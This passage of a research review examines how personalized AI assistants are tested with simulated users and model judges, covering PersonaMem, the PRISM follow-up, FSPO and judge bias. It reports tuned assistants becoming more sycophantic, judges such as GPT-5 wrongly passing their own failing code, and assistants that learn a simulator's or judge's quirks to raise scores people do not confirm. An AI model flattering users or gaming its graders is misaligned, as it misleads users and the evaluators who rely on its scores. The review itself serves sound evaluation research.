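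The PersonaMem series has moved towards subtler evidence of preferences. The original version used 20 invented users who stated their preferences explicitly. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) compared 11 systems on it, and the paper's own system did best, scoring 69.2%. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 invented users who mostly revealed their preferences in passing, for example by asking for help polishing an email that mentions what they like to eat. When the user later asks a question, the assistant has to choose among four sensible replies, only one of which suits that user. GPT-5 wrote the questions and filtered out faulty ones, including any that a chatbot could answer without the history, which left about 30% of them.

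OpenAI's 2025 models scored between 37% and 48%. They did worse when a preference had changed or went against the stereotype for that kind of user, which suggests they were partly guessing from demographics. A model with only four billion weights reached 55% after Jiang and colleagues trained it to keep a short running summary of the user. Scores were still low in *Memory Tax* (2026), where five memory methods running on Qwen3.6-27B scored between 46.7% and 50.2% on part of the benchmark. The best took 35 hours to build its memory, while a plain search of the old conversations took about four minutes to set up and scored 48.7%. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which scatters changing preferences through a long history of tasks, also finds that current agents struggle to infer and update them.

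*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the latest version of PersonaMem, uses four million records of what 200 anonymized real people did on various platforms, instead of users whose preferences were set in advance. This makes the evidence more realistic, but the answer key now depends on interpreting people's behavior.

*Why Bother Me Again?* also uses preset preferences but makes them harder to find. Its four simulated users each have 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should send unprompted reminders. Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life, and five of the 28 settings change over four simulated months. Across 99 sessions, the users reveal their settings only by reacting to what the assistant does.

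The researchers based the users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, so the assistant might recognize them. A model that knew the characters' identities correctly guessed 53.2% of their settings. After the researchers changed the names and places, it correctly guessed 46.4%, close to the 45.2% expected by chance.

The table shows average results for four assistants. Scoring is stricter in the second and third columns than in the first, because the assistant has to get two settings right.

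| Memory | Correct setting | Correct both at work and at home, where these differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Three search-based systems | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| A file of notes, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the right setting | about 99% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

After 99 sessions, the best memory system had closed only about a fifth of the gap between an assistant that knew nothing about the user's preferences and one that had been told them. The search-based systems gained almost nothing, even where they had stored the evidence. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. When the assistant next had to decide whether to send one, its search retrieved the old reminder but not the objection. An assistant that kept a file of notes avoided this problem because it read the whole file,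 but it often applied a rule from one part of the user's life to the other. Ruth's assistant could make the same mistake by putting the statute first in a message to her sister.

Assistants also didn't always act on preferences they knew. On the five hardest settings, which included short answers and hidden reasoning, assistants that had been told the setting and had selected it complied only 60% of the time. For example, one assistant selected hidden reasoning but then added a section giving three reasons.

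### A thousand invented people and 34 real ones

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used invented users to both train and test an assistant. The assistant offers help unprompted during the day, so it has to learn when to speak as well as what to say. The researchers took 1,000 personas based on census statistics and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At each point where the assistant might step in, it proposed something, and the simulated user explained whether this was welcome and how it should have been done. The researchers sorted these preferences into five categories: timing, priorities, how much the assistant may do without asking, communication style, and adapting to the setting.

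About 100,000 such examples taught a small model what users tend to want. It then adapted to each individual through activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that the model computes as it writes. For each category, the system averages these numbers over descriptions of what the user wanted and over replies the user rejected. The difference gives a direction,

*v* = average(wanted) − average(rejected)

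and adding a multiple of *v* while the model writes pushes its replies towards what the user wanted.

Most of the improvement came before any of this individual adaptation, so the assistant had mainly learned what simulated users like in general. Before training, 14% of the model's decisions about whether to step in were right. Training on the whole population raised this to 82%, and steering raised it to about 88%. In situations the model had not trained on, the gain from steering could have been due to chance.

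The assistant had also learned what users played by GPT-4.1 like. When Xuan and colleagues had other models play the users, the same assistant's timing score fell from 0.875 with GPT-4.1 to 0.546 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.404 with Llama 3.1. The users' ratings of its help also fell with Claude, from 0.923 to 0.619, but rose to 0.946 with Llama. A written persona leaves many preferences unspecified, and the model playing the user fills them in.

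The researchers then showed 34 people storyboards of everyday situations, each with a reply from the personalized assistant and one from a non-personalized baseline. They preferred the personalized reply 62% of the time. But that assistant had adapted to invented personas and had no information about the participants. The result suggests its replies were better in general, and doesn't show that it had learned anyone's preferences.

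A second part of the study came closer. The same people went through ten storyboard interactions and gave feedback after each. The assistant adapted to feedback for some people, stayed the same for others, and alternated for the rest. The adaptive assistant got higher average ratings than the unchanging one for satisfaction, trust and three other qualities, and the alternating one generally fell in between. Because each group had only about 11 people, Xuan and colleagues treat these ratings as descriptive.

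### What a recovered preference proves

A method that recovers the tastes of PersonalLLM's users works for people whose tastes are a fixed mix of ten known ones. Ruth may not be such a person. Her preferences may depend on the client, the deadline and what went wrong last time, and she may form some of them only when she sees a reply she likes. Adding more invented users can't show whether her tastes fit the mix, so researchers have to study real people, as they did with few-shot preference optimization, a method trained on invented users.

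In these tests, an assistant's failure is more informative than its success. If an assistant can't learn the preferences of a user who never contradicts herself, when they are definitely in the data, it probably won't learn those of Ruth, who is less consistent and gives fewer hints. Preset users are therefore an easy way to rule out weak assistants before anyone uses a month of Ruth's data to test them. The main exception is an assistant that fails because the simulated user behaves strangely. Mehri and colleagues dropped coding tasks from their benchmark because their simulator didn't imitate users reliably on them.

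Researchers could also use a preset preference to check the full test described earlier. They could give simulated Ruth one extra preference, such as wanting dates written out in full, and add some pairs of replies that differ only in how dates are written. The assistant that practiced with her should pick the right reply more often than the one that practiced with simulated Martin. If the swap control misses this planted preference, it could easily miss Ruth's real ones, so researchers shouldn't take a small gap as evidence that the assistant learned nothing about her.

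## Experiments in which real people check the simulated verdict

Researchers have to run the same comparison with people and with simulators to find out whether a simulated user judges assistants as a real one would, because a preset preference can't show this. Kirk and colleagues did this most directly, by repeating their whole experiment with a simulated version of each participant. Three other studies make looser comparisons but cover things that experiment left out, such as simulators trained on real conversations.

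### What 530 people preferred

In the original PRISM study of 2023, 1,500 people chatted with AI models, rated about 46 replies each, and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four assistants:

- The generic assistant was Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, as Meta released it.
- The pooled assistant was the same model after further training on everyone's 2023 ratings.
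- The individual assistant had similar training, but also read ten learned vectors (lists of numbers) that differed from person to person.
- The prompted assistant was a generic model with a written description of the person in its prompt. For some people this gave only demographic facts, and for others it included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their 2023 data.

The pooled and individual assistants both learned from pairs of replies to the same prompt. If someone preferred reply *y*₁ to reply *y*₂ for prompt *x*, training tries to increase

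*m* = β · [log(π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)) − log(π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*))]

where π₀ is the model before training, π is the model now, and β is a setting. The number *m* grows as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The pooled assistant's training minimizes −log σ(*m*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the individual assistant, the training calculates *m* once with the person's own vectors and once with a generic set, and minimizes

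loss = −α · log σ(*m* with own vectors) − (1 − α) · log σ(*m* with generic vectors)

where α sets how much the personal fit counts. Each person's vectors are a weighted mix of a set that everyone shares. The method therefore assumes, like the formula behind PersonalLLM's users, that anyone's taste is a blend of common ingredients.

Each participant completed four rounds. One round was on any topic they chose, and the other three covered their values, a controversial subject, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed an opening message, read the replies from all four assistants and picked the best. Then they chatted with the assistants side by side for at least two minutes, and ranked and rated them. Kirk and colleagues hid the assistants' identities and shuffled their positions in every round.

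| Assistant | Share of first replies picked | Rating compared with generic (100-point scale) | Hypothetical weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The individual assistant did best, but people rated it only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, a gap that is probably not due to chance. In the rankings, the individual assistant beat the pooled one only 51% of the time, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on many people's ratings, and adapting to each person added little.

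Forty-six ratings may be too few to learn someone's taste. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may also have returned to the topics they raised in 2023, in which case the pooled assistant could already have learned what people who ask about a topic such as religion tend to like. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statement still represented their preferences. The experiment also had no swap control, in which participants talk to an assistant that uses someone else's vectors, so even the 1.46 points might come from the different training method and not from a personal fit.

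Reply length explains part of the differences in the table. First replies averaged 355 characters for the two tuned assistants, 306 for the generic assistant and 262 for the prompted one, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the individual assistant still beat the generic one, but most of the prompted assistant's disadvantage in picks and rankings disappeared. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence against written profiles, especially since Kirk and colleagues used small models and did little to optimize the prompts.

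The tuned assistants were also more sycophantic and behaved more like a friend, and people tended to rate both traits highly. Ruth might also rate flattery highly in the moment and regret it later.

### GPT-4o in each person's place

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant. They gave it the person's demographics, their description of their values, and their statement about how an AI should behave, but not the person's ratings, which the individual assistant had learned from.

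In one version, the simulator read the person's four conversations and ranked the assistants. In another, it held its own conversations with all four assistants, for as many turns as the person had, and then ranked them. The comparison covers 1,855 rounds by 497 people.

To compare the overall results, Kirk and colleagues reduced each set of rankings to one number per assistant, called its worth and written λ. The worths determine how likely each assistant is to come first:

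P(assistant *j* comes first) = λ*ⱼ* / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄)

The worths from the human rankings were 0.31 for the individual assistant, 0.30 for the pooled one, 0.22 for the generic one and 0.17 for the prompted one. The probability that one assistant beats another is its worth divided by the sum of their two worths. For the individual assistant against the pooled one, this is 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.30), the 51% above.

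| Source of the ranking | Correlation with the human worths | Picked the person's favorite | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25% | 0 |
| Simulator, after its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulator, after reading the person's conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | – | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. A ranking of four assistants contains six pairs, and

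tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

A tau of 0.11 means that the simulator ordered about 56% of pairs the same way the person did, compared with 50% for guessing. After reading the person's conversations, it matched them on about 61%. The person's own ratings agreed with their ranking on about 79% of pairs. The ratings and ranking came from the same round, so this figure may be higher than it would be if people had given them on different days.

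The 32.3% looks even weaker next to an average-user baseline. The individual assistant had a worth of 0.31, so it was people's favorite in about 31% of rounds. A simulator that knew nothing about the person and always named this assistant as the favorite would therefore have done almost as well as the one that had the person's profile and held whole conversations. The simulator that read the person's conversations did clearly better than this baseline, perhaps because those conversations contained the person's own reactions.

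### How the averages came out right

The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are less impressive than they look because they cover only four assistants, two of which people liked about equally and clearly preferred to the other two. A simulator that reproduced the human worths exactly but swapped those of the top two assistants would still get a correlation of 0.99.

The simulator that read the conversations had a higher correlation than the one that held its own, but it ranked the pooled assistant above the individual one, the opposite of the human result. The simulator that held its own conversations ranked all four assistants in the right order. A third version, which began with the person's real opening message, swapped the bottom two assistants but still reached a correlation of 0.95.

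Only the comparison between the individual and pooled assistants isolates personal learning, so an error there matters more for testing Ruth's assistant than an error anywhere else. But the gap between them with real people was so small that it would have been hard for any simulator to detect, so the simulator that got the order right may have been lucky.

The simulators also tended to pick whichever assistant came first in their prompt. The assistants were shuffled across four positions, so each position should win 25% of the time. Among people, each position's share was between 23.2% and 28.6%. The simulator that held its own conversations ranked the first assistant best in 44.9% of rounds and the last best in 7.2%. For the simulator that read the person's conversations, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%.

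Because the order was shuffled, this bias helped and hurt every assistant about equally and mostly canceled out in the averages. Still, an individual's simulated favorite often depended on the order of the text. Researchers could reduce this problem by showing the simulator the same four conversations in several orders and averaging its rankings, but that wouldn't give it any new information about the person.

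### Conversations that the real people did not have

Real and simulated participants received the same instructions but talked about different things. Simulated participants favored general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, or news from after GPT-4o's training. The simulated participants also resembled each other much more than the real ones did, most of all when discussing emotional wellbeing.

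Kirk and colleagues had another model score the messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. Real users averaged 7.28 for naturalness and simulated users 2.27. Simulated users scored higher than real users for flattering or agreeing with the assistant (3.41 versus 1.18) and for repeating details from their profile (3.62 versus 1.36).

The assistants, in turn, were more opinionated (by 1.25 points), more specific (by 0.85) and more sycophantic (by 0.41) with simulated users than with real ones. A simulated verdict can therefore be wrong even if the simulator judges well, because the real person would have received different replies.

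These differences may also grow during a conversation. With real users, when either side became more sycophantic, the other tended to do the same in its next message. With simulated users, the assistant tended to become less sycophantic after a sycophantic message. This is a small problem in a two-minute comparison, but it could be a big one in a test lasting weeks, where the assistant adapts to everything the simulator writes.

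Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a common but fairly naive simulator, a prompted GPT-4o, and that more advanced methods might do better. But PRISM would be a poor source of data for fine-tuning a simulator of each person. In 2023 it recorded about five short conversations per person, or roughly 18 messages, while each of PALATE's volunteers wrote about 1,000 messages.

### Which data people are willing to share

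A better simulator of Ruth would need more of her data. Kirk and colleagues asked the returning participants to rate six sources of information that an assistant could use to personalize its replies. The scores average their answers to three questions about how useful each source would be, whether they would keep control, and whether they would feel comfortable.

| What the assistant would learn from | Average score out of 100 |
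|---|---|
| Instructions the person has written | 76 |
| The person's ratings of replies | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic facts | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Physical reactions, recorded by camera | 36 |

People preferred methods in which they deliberately tell the assistant something. Chat history, the main data used to fine-tune a simulator, scored about 71 for usefulness but only 62 for comfort and 58 for control. The survey asked about an assistant that adapts to its user, and people might be less comfortable with a model that imitates them.

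### Assistants that practiced with a simulator

A simulator can also give an assistant practice, and people can then judge whether the practice helped. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. After each practice conversation of up to five turns, two judge models scored the assistant from 0 to 10, and training made high-scoring behavior more likely.

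The simplest simulator was an ordinary assistant model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, much like UserLM. Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from there.

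| Comparison | How often people chose the assistant named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with role-played user vs. no practice | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Practice with fine-tuned user vs. no practice | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Practice with fine-tuned user vs. practice with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Practicing with the fine-tuned user helped the assistants, but practicing with the role-played user made no difference that people could detect. Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not practiced with. The table shows the judges' scores, converted to a 100-point scale.

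| Who played the user in the test | No practice | Practice with role-played user | Practice with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned user, new to all the assistants | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A company that tested only with the role-played user would conclude that practicing with it raised the assistant's score by 20 points and that both kinds of practice worked equally well. The results with real people contradict both conclusions. Tests with either fine-tuned user correctly show that the two practiced assistants differ. One of these fine-tuned users was trained on conversations from a different period and with different chatbots, so the result doesn't depend on testing an assistant with the same simulator it practiced with.

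But even with the fine-tuned users, the assistant that practiced with the role-played user scored 12 points higher than the unpracticed one, and people noticed no such improvement. Part of the reason may be that the same judges scored both the practice and this test, so the assistants could have learned what those judges score highly. The simulated conversations also covered many kinds of task, while people only did writing tasks.

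Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a benchmark built from 1,024 real conversations, with different judge models. Practice with the simplest role-played user gave the assistant a 55.4% win rate over the unpracticed assistant. The win rate was 59.9% when each practice conversation started with a real user's opening message, and 61.3% when the role-played user had personality instructions, such as being impatient. Practice with the fine-tuned user gave a 68.4% win rate. The fine-tuned user's advantage over the simplest role-played user was largest in creative writing and not statistically significant in math or coding.

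Larger simulators helped only if they were fine-tuned. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%, but using newer and larger models to role-play users brought no clear gain. This fits the finding by Naous and colleagues that better assistants don't make better simulated users.

The fine-tuned user was trained on many people's messages. The experiment is good evidence for training Ruth's simulator on human messages instead of relying on a persona prompt, but it can't show whether training on Ruth's own messages would improve the simulator further.

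### Adding a profile of the user

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detailed user profile makes a prompted simulator more reliable. Across 909 conversations, 107 people used nine chatbots for math tutoring or document writing and rated them from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each user on the same task, and another version of GPT-4o rated the chatbot on the same scale.

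Without a profile, the simulator was given only the task and some background. Profiles added details such as how long the person's messages were, how often they asked for clarification, and which mathematical concepts they understood. For each task, Dou and colleagues sorted the conversations into 27 groups by chatbot and by difficulty level or document type. They compared the simulated and human ratings of these groups using rank correlation, which measures how closely the two orderings agree. The best profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

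For tutoring, the best profile described only how the person interacts. Describing their writing style made little difference, and simulators that sounded more like the person did not always match human ratings more closely.

The profiles, like UserRepGen-4B's descriptions, had an unfair advantage because GPT-4o wrote each one from the same conversation the simulator then had to reproduce. The simulators still did poorly on single conversations. The table gives the rank correlations for the best profiles.

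| What the ratings describe | Math tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine chatbots | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Some of the low agreement on single conversations comes from real differences between people. Among pairs of people who used the same chatbot to write about the same topic, 78.5% gave it different ratings, and 41.9% differed by more than one point. A simulator has to predict such differences to be useful for testing personalization.

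The rank correlation of 0.37 for documents shows that simulators can fail at ranking systems too. Seven of the nine chatbots had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and the simulator could not put such similar chatbots in the right order. An ordinary correlation, which uses the size of the ratings and not just their order, was 0.93 for the same chatbots. It was probably so high because Phi-3 medium was much worse than the others. The correlation of 0.98 in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues has the same weakness, which matters most to a company choosing between several good assistants.

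### From invented users to 50 real ones

Researchers can also develop a method entirely on invented users and then try it on people. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FSPO* with few-shot preference optimization. The assistant reads a few of a user's earlier choices between two replies, then answers a new question to suit that user. To train it, the researchers created 1,500 personas and had a language model choose between replies on each persona's behalf. In each training step, the assistant sees some of a persona's choices and learns to favor the reply the persona picked on another question.

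Many personas were too vague to determine a choice. If a persona included nothing about food, for example, the model might pick a vegan recipe in one question and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers therefore had the model choose at random and add a line to the persona to keep later choices consistent. This reduced the average uncertainty of a choice from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69. A score of 0.13 corresponds to making the same choice about 97% of the time, which is more consistent than real people usually are.

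With invented users, the personalized assistant's replies beat those of the same model without personalization 82.6% of the time. The researchers then recruited 50 people, who made choices for the assistant to learn from and then judged replies to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalized reply 68.2% of the time. The personalized assistant won 72.3% of the time against a model fine-tuned on a range of replies from the same dataset.

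Nearly the whole drop from 82.6% to 68.2% could come from people choosing inconsistently, rather than from the assistant understanding real people less well. Suppose the assistant's reply is the one a person would normally favor in 82.6% of cases, but the person picks their normal favorite only 80% of the time. The assistant would then win 0.826 × 0.8 + 0.174 × 0.2, or about 70%, of comparisons. Singh and colleagues did not report asking anyone the same question twice, so the size of this effect is unknown.

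It's also unclear how much of the 68.2% comes from personalization. In the test with invented users, an ordinary preference-tuned model, which apparently saw none of the user's choices, beat the unpersonalized model 72.4% of the time. The human study didn't include such a model or any replies written for somebody else. As with the assistants in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, much of the benefit may come from learning what most people like.

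### Ranking assistants and judging for one person

Two of the four studies, Kirk et al. and Dou et al., compared simulators with people both on averages and on individual people or conversations. Their simulators could usually tell when one assistant was clearly better than another, but were poor at predicting an individual's verdict. The other two studies compared only averages, and both found larger improvements in simulated tests than in tests with people.

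A simulator can match the average human result without capturing any individual's preferences. In the human rankings, the individual assistant beat the generic one 59% of the time. A simulator that picked the individual assistant at random 59% of the time, regardless of whom it was simulating, would reproduce that result almost exactly over thousands of rounds. But it would agree with the person in any single round only 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²).

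Such a simulator could still help a company decide which assistant to release to everyone, as long as one is clearly better, and some human judgments could help correct its errors. But it would make the swap control useless, because the gap would be about zero for any assistant, as it would be with digital twins that are too much alike. Repeating the test with hundreds of people would make that estimate more precise without showing whether the assistant had learned their preferences.

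## How the test can end up confirming itself

A circular evaluation is a test whose result depends on errors or data that the tested system shares with whatever tests it. Suppose a simulator of Ruth is trained on a month of her conversations and wrongly learns that she dislikes tables, because her cases that month happened not to need any. An assistant practices with the simulator, stops using tables, and gets a high score from a judge built from the same conversations. Ruth likes tables, but the test misses the error because nobody asked her.

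*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of circularity in testing search engines. A researcher declares that the top ten documents found by one search method are the relevant ones, then reports that this method finds relevant documents perfectly. Nobody would accept that result, but circularity is harder to spot in tests of personalization, because the models may also agree for the good reason that they have all learned something true about the person.

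The full design described earlier limits the danger by scoring the assistant on choices that Ruth made herself. But Ruth can provide only a limited number of choices, and once they run out, researchers are likely to let the simulator or its judge score the assistant, as PALATE does.

### What the simulator's errors do to the score

Suppose Ruth's simulator picks the same reply as Ruth 70% of the time, and the assistant picks the same reply as the simulator 80% of the time. These two figures don't determine how often the assistant agrees with Ruth. If there are only two replies and the simulator picks the one Ruth rejected, an assistant that disagrees with the simulator picks the same reply as Ruth.

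Out of 100 choices, the simulator is wrong about Ruth on 30, and the assistant departs from the simulator on 20. Let *d* be the number of departures that fall on the simulator's errors. The assistant is then wrong on the 30 − *d* errors it repeated and on the 20 − *d* correct choices it departed from, so

agreement with Ruth = 100 − (30 − *d*) − (20 − *d*) = 50 + 2*d*

Since *d* can be anything from 0 to 20, the assistant agrees with Ruth somewhere between 50% and 90% of the time.

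| When the assistant departs from the simulator | *d* | Agreement with Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the simulator is right | 0 | 50% |
| Equally often whether it is right or wrong | 6 | 62% |
| Only when the simulator is wrong | 20 | 90% |

In general, if the simulator matches the person at rate *s* and the assistant matches the simulator at rate *a*, the assistant matches the person at a rate between |*s* + *a* − 1| and 1 − |*s* − *a*|. A simulator that was right 95% of the time would narrow the range for this assistant to 75–85%.

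An assistant that knew Ruth perfectly would match the simulator on only 70 of the 100 choices. An assistant that scores 80% must therefore have repeated the simulator's mistakes on at least 10 choices, yet the test would rank it above the perfect one. Any score higher than the simulator's agreement with Ruth is a warning sign, but researchers can only notice it if they have measured that agreement. An assistant with a lower score may also have copied some of the simulator's errors.

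Several things can make the assistant and the simulator err together, which reduces *d* and moves the true figure towards the bottom of the range.

### When both models have read the same messages

Ruth's assistant may have a memory of her past conversations, and the simulator may have been trained on the same ones. If she once asked for one-line answers because she was late for a hearing, the simulator may have learned to demand them, and the assistant may find the request in its memory. The assistant's answers then match the simulator's demands, even though the assistant didn't learn the preference during the test and Ruth no longer wants one-line answers.

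Researchers can avoid this by starting with a copy of the assistant that has none of Ruth's history, so that it can learn about her only from the simulator. This is harder with people who publish a lot. Branwen's website is public, so both underlying models were probably trained on it. For someone like him, researchers could use only choices made after both models were trained, and count only the assistant's improvement over its score before the first session.

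### When both models have the same base

Ruth's messages don't cover most of her tastes, so the simulator's underlying model has to fill the gaps. If the assistant runs on the same model, it will probably fill them in the same way. Its guess about what a busy lawyer wants will then match the simulator's, and the test will count the match as knowledge of Ruth.

The closest evidence comes from studies of models that judge text written by themselves or related models. In an early study, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found a link between how well models recognized their own news summaries and how strongly they favored them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated that experiment and three others with a better control. A judge that votes for its own inferior answer may just be unsure, because it probably also judges badly on questions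 it answered badly. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and checked whether the judge voted for it just as often.

On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. On one set of open-ended questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, but only 6.8 points of this came from the answers being its own. Among the Qwen2.5 models on the same questions, the corresponding figure rose from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 32 billion, so better judges may not solve the problem.

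Strict scoring criteria don't remove self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models check answers against criteria that a program could also verify. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, though 97% of its verdicts were correct. On a benchmark of medical advice, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication, which would make up most of a rubric for Ruth, were more vulnerable than those about accuracy. But Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own medical answers than on other models'.

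*Claw-Eval* (2026) comes closer to a test with simulated users, because one model, normally Claude, plays both the user and the judge. When GPT-5.4 filled both roles instead, its own score as an assistant fell by 13.1 points, while the other two assistants lost an average of 25.0. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, Gemini lost 7.9 points and the others lost 5.2 each. GPT therefore lost less than the other assistants when tested by its own family, while Gemini lost slightly more. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in all three versions.

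Since even the direction of the effect varies, researchers have to measure it for the models they use. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) offers a simple way to do so, which keeps the answer fixed and changes only the judge:

bias = (average rank from outside judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias score is 2. A model that writes good answers isn't scored as biased for ranking them highly, because the outside judges rank them highly too.

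PALATE needs this kind of check because its simulators overlap with the chatbots it ranks. Its judge, GPT-5.5, is also from the same model family as two of the chatbots, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1. Those two took the top two places on the shared rubric for single replies, and they may deserve them. When Zhu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro judge a sample again, the rankings on that rubric correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.89 and 0.84. For whole conversations, the correlations were only 0.70 and 0.53. The choice of judge may therefore matter more in a test that follows an assistant over many sessions.

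### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor an unrelated model that was trained on a related model's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other. The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate with the judge whose answers it was trained on exceeds its average win rate across that judge and another. A copy that wins 60% of the time with the first judge and 40% with the second averages 50%, so its score is 20%.

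| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| One trained from the other | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

All these figures come from one small model. The first figure and the last two come from comparisons between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, even when each judge had written the training answers itself. Leakage, where it occurred, was worse on subjective questions, including writing tasks, than on mathematics.

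The judges could not identify which copies had learned from them, but a simple classifier identified the source of an answer 82.4% of the time, so the copies had picked up recognizable patterns. For one pair, rewriting the answers to remove those patterns of style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score also depended on how the model learned. Fine-tuning it on complete answers gave the 23.6%, training it on the large model's choices between answers gave 5.2%, and showing it a few answers in the prompt gave −2.7%. An assistant that stores notes on Ruth in memory may therefore be less exposed to this effect than one that updates its weights. That is only a guess, because Ruth's simulator writes a user's messages, not model answers.

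The obvious precaution is to use an assistant, a simulator and a judge from different companies. Dietz and colleagues also suggest using a panel of judges and not counting the vote of any judge related to the system being tested. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Judges from different companies can also share a bias. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found that four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic all gave overall scores that matched their style scores almost exactly. One judge's score for a model fell by 13% when the researchers put a factual error into every answer, but by 96% when they made the tone sarcastic. If the user were a lawyer who would much rather have a rude answer than a false one, a panel of such judges would agree with each other and still misjudge what the lawyer wanted.

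### When the judge comes from the same history

PALATE builds each person's simulator and rubric from the same training conversations, so a coincidence in them can affect both. Suppose that in her training conversations, Ruth happened to type "ok thanks" mostly after replies she liked. The rubric would treat the phrase as approval, and the simulator would type it often. The judge would then find a lot of approval based only on that coincidence.

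Researchers can reduce the problem by building the judge and the simulator from different cases, and by checking each separately against choices that weren't used to build either. They can also score the same conversations with and without the simulator's reactions. If the ranking of assistants changes a lot, it depends heavily on the simulator.

Agreement between two scores is weak evidence if one model produces both. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, the simulated user's own rating and a rubric shared by all users both ranked the file of notes first among the memory systems. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave both scores, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the agreement. They therefore had 418 of the cases judged again by Claude Sonnet 5, which was neither an assistant nor a simulator in the benchmark.

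### When a model certifies the likeness

A language model often judges whether a simulator resembles the person, as in the fooling test. If the judge and the simulator share a stereotype of how a busy lawyer writes, the judge will approve a simulator that fits the stereotype better than Ruth does.

In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), for example, prompted simulators matched written personas more closely than the real people those personas described. A Gemini judge scored how well the messages fit the persona, giving the simulators 0.96 and the people 0.89. With GPT-5.6 as an outside judge, the gap shrank but didn't close, with scores of 0.85 and 0.82.

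An easy precaution is to include the real person's messages in the check, as this study did. If a simulator scores higher than the person, it is following the judge's idea of that person. A stronger remedy is to test the simulator on Ruth's own choices between replies, because that test doesn't rely on a model to judge who sounds like her.

### When the assistant practices with its own examiner

An assistant trained to do well with a simulator may learn the simulator's peculiarities, which will raise its score on a test that uses the same simulator. Suh and colleagues' assistant gained 20 points with the role-played user it had practiced with, but real people noticed no improvement. The damage can also grow during a conversation. When they tested a similar assistant with a more realistic simulator, it fell further behind a better-trained assistant with each turn. The gap stayed about the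 same when they used the simulator it had practiced with.

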